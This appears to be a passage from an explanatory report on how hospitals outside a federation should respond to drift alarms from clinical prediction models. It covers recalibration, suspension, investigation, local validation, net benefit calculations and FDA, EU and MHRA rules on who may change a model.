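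The result depends on how often the model is right about the cases involved. Without a notice, seeing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If those effects held elsewhere, showing predictions would help when more than 63% of them were correct. A model that is right half the time would not meet that threshold, but a clinical model may well exceed it for patients whom a detector flags merely as unusual. For those patients, showing the prediction with a warning could be better than withholding it, although neither experiment tested this with clinicians.

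## Deciding which alarm leads to which action

A unit error, a younger population and a rarer outcome can all set off the same alarm, but they need different remedies. Researchers disagree about whether to start by letting the software adjust the model, stopping its predictions, or changing nothing until somebody has found the cause. There is also a case for testing the model on local patients at every hospital, with or without an alarm.

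### Adjusting the model automatically

Automatic adjustment is fast and needs few staff. A small hospital may have nobody who can investigate an alarm, and a faulty model keeps producing wrong predictions until somebody does. ShiftEx automatically moves members of a federation to a different model when their data cross a threshold. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using refusal rates to trigger fine-tuning. In the Toronto mortality study, retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a schedule.

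Some statisticians recommend recalibrating a model once outcomes show that it is miscalibrated. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) criticise the habit of adjusting a model without asking why its predicted risks were wrong. They quote Steyerberg and others, who wrote in 2004 that a model needs recalibration if its calibration intercept or slope differs significantly from the ideal value. They also describe a 2009 method by Baker that recalibrates every model as part of evaluating it. Van Calster and others (2019), another of their examples, say only that analysts should consider updating a poorly calibrated model.

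The main weakness of automatic adjustment is that software cannot tell a lasting difference between patients from a data error or a temporary change. Adjusting the model to wrongly converted values, for example, only hides the mistake. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a similar problem. A model from hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery, but it is miscalibrated at hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's approach, recalibrating the model makes it worse for hospital B's future patients.

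The model's own effect on care can also distort retraining. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) present the consensus of an expert group hosted by the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices. They point out that a sepsis model can prompt early treatment, which changes both the patients' condition and what doctors order. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If early antibiotics prevent this in 20 of them, the retraining data contain only 20 cases of serious illness in this group. The retrained model then estimates the risk for similar patients at 20% instead of 40%, and may no longer flag them.

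Recalibrating a model does not always improve its calibration. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* (2026) tested the tool on 947 medical and 1,212 surgical patients in Switzerland. The original versions were well calibrated, but the recalibrated ones consistently underestimated the risk. An outside hospital also usually has no outcomes to fine-tune the model with when its first alarm goes off.

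### Stopping the predictions

Stopping the predictions takes effect at once, needs no outcome data and is easy to reverse. At a hospital that has not yet started using the model, it only means clinicians carry on as before. Rotalinti and colleagues list temporary suspension as a possible response to a sudden, large change that affects a system for diagnosis or triage. For a small, gradual change in a screening system, they suggest closer monitoring and planned recalibration.

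In another reported case, an AI system for breast cancer screening recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although nobody had changed the AI. Pausing the AI would have made sense. A hospital can notice a tripling of recalls long before it knows which women have cancer.

A hospital outside the federation with enough patients will nearly always trigger an alarm, so stopping the model after every alarm would keep almost every outside hospital from using it. Some of those hospitals would lose a model that still ranks patients well, as Ulmer and colleagues' mortality model did on a second database. Such a rule also encourages hospitals to treat the absence of an alarm as permission to use the model, which is unsafe because pure concept shift sets off no alarm. The expert group's distinction between sudden and gradual change is little help, since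 an outside hospital already differs from the federation on its first day.

### Investigating first

Swaminathan and colleagues argue that the first response to miscalibration should be to look for its cause, because the cause determines the remedy and may also apply elsewhere. One example is a model that predicts prostate biopsy results. Research studies record nearly every relative with prostate cancer, even a distant one who had a harmless cancer in old age. Ordinary clinics tend to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age, so a recorded family history indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in a research study. Once a supplier knows this, it can ask every new hospital how it records family history, without collecting any more outcomes.

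An investigation takes time, expertise and good data, which Swaminathan and colleagues admit may not be available. It may also fail. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, working out how much each cause contributes to a loss of performance is still an unsolved problem, even when the causes are clear. If the model stays in use during an open-ended investigation, the hospital is in effect ignoring the alarm. The investigation therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what clinicians see in the meantime.

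The expert group proposes looking first for a loss of performance, then for changes in patients or measurements, and finally for changes in how staff define or record the outcome. An outside hospital that doesn't yet have outcome data can't start with performance, so it should first check measurements and definitions, which it can do within days, and check performance when the outcomes arrive.

### Testing at every hospital, alarm or not

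In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. They propose testing the model on old records, then running it in silent mode, and then fine-tuning it on the data from the silent run. They argue that success at a few other hospitals is weak evidence that a model will work at a new one, especially if it uses information about how a hospital operates. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask how that was possible. They also note that after criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

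Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also expect performance to vary, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time (*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, 2023). It is less clear how often to repeat the test. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predict death in hospital could remain effective for more than a year before a gradual decline made retraining necessary.

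Swaminathan and colleagues reply that local validation would give a more accurate picture of each hospital but is not currently feasible everywhere. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive-care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and 5,000 separate studies of one sepsis model would cost too much and take too long. Local studies would indeed be slow in small units. A five-bed unit that is always full and whose patients stay four days on average treats about 456 patients a year. If 10% of them develop sepsis, the unit needs more than two years to record 100 cases.

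The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, and Nigam Shah is an author of both papers. A small unit can't confirm that a model is well calibrated, but it can find a gross error within weeks, and a supplier can run the same automated comparison at every hospital instead of organising thousands of studies. Local testing is the only one of these responses that can reveal concept shift, so it should happen whether or not there is an alarm. Routine fine-tuning after the silent run is the weaker part of the proposal. Youssef and colleagues say even small amounts of local data can be valuable for this, but small samples are usually better for recalibration.

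### Measuring whether the model is worth using

Once a hospital has outcomes, it can compare its options by their *net benefit*, which puts true and false positives on one scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

TP is the number of flagged patients who have the outcome, FP is the number of flagged patients who don't, and *n* is the total number of patients. The threshold *t* is the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. A threshold of 20% means the hospital would accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive.

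Suppose a model overestimates risk at an outside hospital. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 30 who have the outcome and 120 who don't. Its net benefit is 0.030 − 0.120 × 0.25, or 0, which is no better than leaving it off. After recalibration, fewer patients exceed the threshold, and the model flags 20 with the outcome and 40 without. The net benefit rises to 0.020 − 0.040 × 0.25, or 0.010, although the AUROC is unchanged. This gain is equivalent to finding 10 more patients with the outcome per 1,000 with no false alarms.

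The recalibrated model also misses 10 patients whom the original model flagged. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The table varies only this relative harm and keeps both lists of flagged patients fixed.

| False alarms that are as bad as one miss | Threshold *t* | Model off | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0 | −0.030 | 0 |
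| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 19 | 5% | 0 | 0.024 | 0.018 |

If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, the original model does harm and the hospital should turn it off. If a miss is more than eight times as bad, the original model's longer list is better than the recalibrated model's. In practice, a hospital with a threshold of 10% would lower the recalibrated model's cut-off to 10%, which would lengthen its list.

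The net benefit of zero for leaving the model off assumes that nobody receives treatment without a flag. If, among 1,000 patients, clinicians on their own would treat 18 who need it and 20 who don't, their net benefit at a threshold of 20% is 0.018 − 0.020 × 0.25, or 0.013. That is slightly better than the recalibrated model's 0.010, but chance could explain the difference. With a sample of this size, the 95% interval for the model's net benefit runs from about 0.001 to 0.019.

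### From pattern to action

A hospital should work through this table from top to bottom, because a data error can imitate any of the later patterns.

| What the hospital finds | Action | What clinicians see meanwhile | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable is off by a constant factor or missing for everyone (mapping error) | Correct the data and repeat the test, without changing the model | No predictions that rely on the faulty variable | The hospital's data staff, with the supplier's specifications |
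| Patients differ, but estimated performance is sound | Confirm this in silent mode, then use the model unchanged | No predictions before the first outcomes, unless the model is already in use | The hospital |
| The model ranks patients well, but the outcome is much rarer or more common than predicted (changed prevalence) | Check the outcome's definition, then correct the intercept | No risk percentages | The supplier, using the hospital's outcomes |
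| The model ranks patients poorly, and there are enough cases to be sure | Look for missing variables and differences in care, then fine-tune the model or reject it | No predictions | The hospital stops the model, and the supplier decides whether to fine-tune it |
| The detector raises no alarm, but local outcomes show that the predictions are wrong | Believe the outcomes, check definitions and look for concept shift | No predictions | The hospital stops the model, and both investigate |

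In the second row, the model can still cause problems. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a different mix of patients can change how many exceed a treatment threshold even when the model remains accurate. If 10% of the federation's patients exceed it but 20% of the outside hospital's do, staff will have twice as many flags to deal with. The hospital then needs more staff or a higher threshold, since recalibration would make accurate risk estimates wrong.

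In the fourth row, the hospital should compare the model's net benefit with that of its own clinicians before rejecting the model, because a low AUROC may only mean that the hospital's patients have similar risks.

### Before the outcomes arrive

A hospital that has never used the model can keep it in silent mode while waiting. Suppose the hospital has 200 patients a month. Using a sound model, with a net benefit of 0.010, would gain the equivalent of 2 true positives a month, while using a harmful one, with a net benefit of −0.030, would lose the equivalent of 6. Showing the predictions for a month is worthwhile on average only if the hospital is at least 75% sure that the model is sound, and a lack of alarms does not justify that much confidence.

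The time until outcomes are known also affects how much benefit the hospital loses by testing the model in silent mode. Over three years, a sound model would give this hospital a benefit equivalent to 72 true positives. If outcomes appear within days, a month in silent mode is long enough to expose a gross error and loses the equivalent of 2 true positives. If the outcome is death within a year, the same test takes 13 months and loses the equivalent of 26. In that case, the hospital should first test the model on old records.

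An alarm is harder to deal with at a hospital that already uses the model, because staff may rely on the model. If the fault produces too many flags and missing a sick patient would be seriously harmful, showing the flags with a warning can be safer than removing them. If the fault makes sick patients look healthy, the hospital should stop the model and tell clinicians it is off, so they don't assume a patient without a flag is well.

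Early outcomes can be misleading. A hospital that tracks deaths within 30 days of surgery learns of a death on day 3 immediately, but must wait until day 30 to count a survivor. If it calculates the death rate from everyone whose outcome it knows, the rate will look far too high, so it should count only patients who had surgery at least 30 days ago.

The hospital should also decide in advance when to review the results and how large a loss of performance would make it stop using the model. Guan and colleagues define degradation as performance that falls below the level on the validation data by more than a preset margin. Setting this margin beforehand prevents staff from adjusting it to suit the results.

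### Who may change the model

A hospital can usually correct its own data, run a model in silent mode or stop using it. If the model is a medical device, changing it is normally up to the supplier. This can include setting a new decision threshold, which Rotalinti and colleagues describe as a change that the manufacturer makes on clinical advice and that has a large effect on safety.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan list the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make a listed change by the agreed method without a new application, but will probably need one if it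 makes the change in some other way. The current version, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts.

The 2024 text explicitly allows for changes at a single clinical site. The plan should specify which local conditions justify a change, how often updates will occur and whether software will make them automatically. For automatic updates, FDA suggests limiting how much they can change the model. For example, a supplier could plan to correct the intercept at any hospital where the number of cases differs from the predicted number by more than 25%, once there have been at least 100 cases and the correction has been tested on later patients. The guidance is not legally binding. It addresses manufacturers, so it doesn't give hospitals a way to fine-tune a model themselves.

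Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Without one, a supplier that wants to recalibrate a model for one hospital has to work out whether the change needs a new application.

Some clinical models are not medical devices under American law, so these plans don't apply to them. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the conditions for this exemption, which software that analyses medical images cannot meet. A model that uses laboratory results to advise clinicians may qualify if they can understand the basis for its advice. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, FDA's guidance of January 2026 no longer automatically treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but urgency still makes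 that classification more likely. The rules may change again, since AI is among FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In the European Union, medical AI is likely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, which places duties on suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. Rotalinti and colleagues wrote that the Act's requirements would phase in through August 2027, but a later law has postponed the high-risk duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which should include medical devices. Existing medical device rules apply in the meantime.

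The Act's original 2024 text requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. A hospital must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which comes close to requiring it to compare its data with the data the model was designed for. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's legal duties, so fine-tuning its own copy could make it responsible for the whole model. Changes that the supplier planned for in its original assessment do not count as substantial.

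The MHRA-hosted consensus, which is advisory, says that emerging rules make the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring a model and managing changes in its performance. Regulators enforce this through audits and reporting duties and do not usually monitor models continuously themselves. The experts expect clinicians to help investigate the causes of a change, and warn that a change with little clinical effect can still breach equality or data protection law if it disadvantages a particular group.

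None of these documents sets separate rules for hospitals outside a federation. FDA's provision for single sites could cover them, and the expert group counts differences between places as a possible cause of drift. But unlike an ordinary manufacturer, a federation has the practical problem that its training data are spread over hospitals that may have no contract with the outside hospital. Before installation, the outside hospital and the supplier should agree on who will respond to an alarm, which participating hospitals will help investigate it, and who can turn the model off at night.
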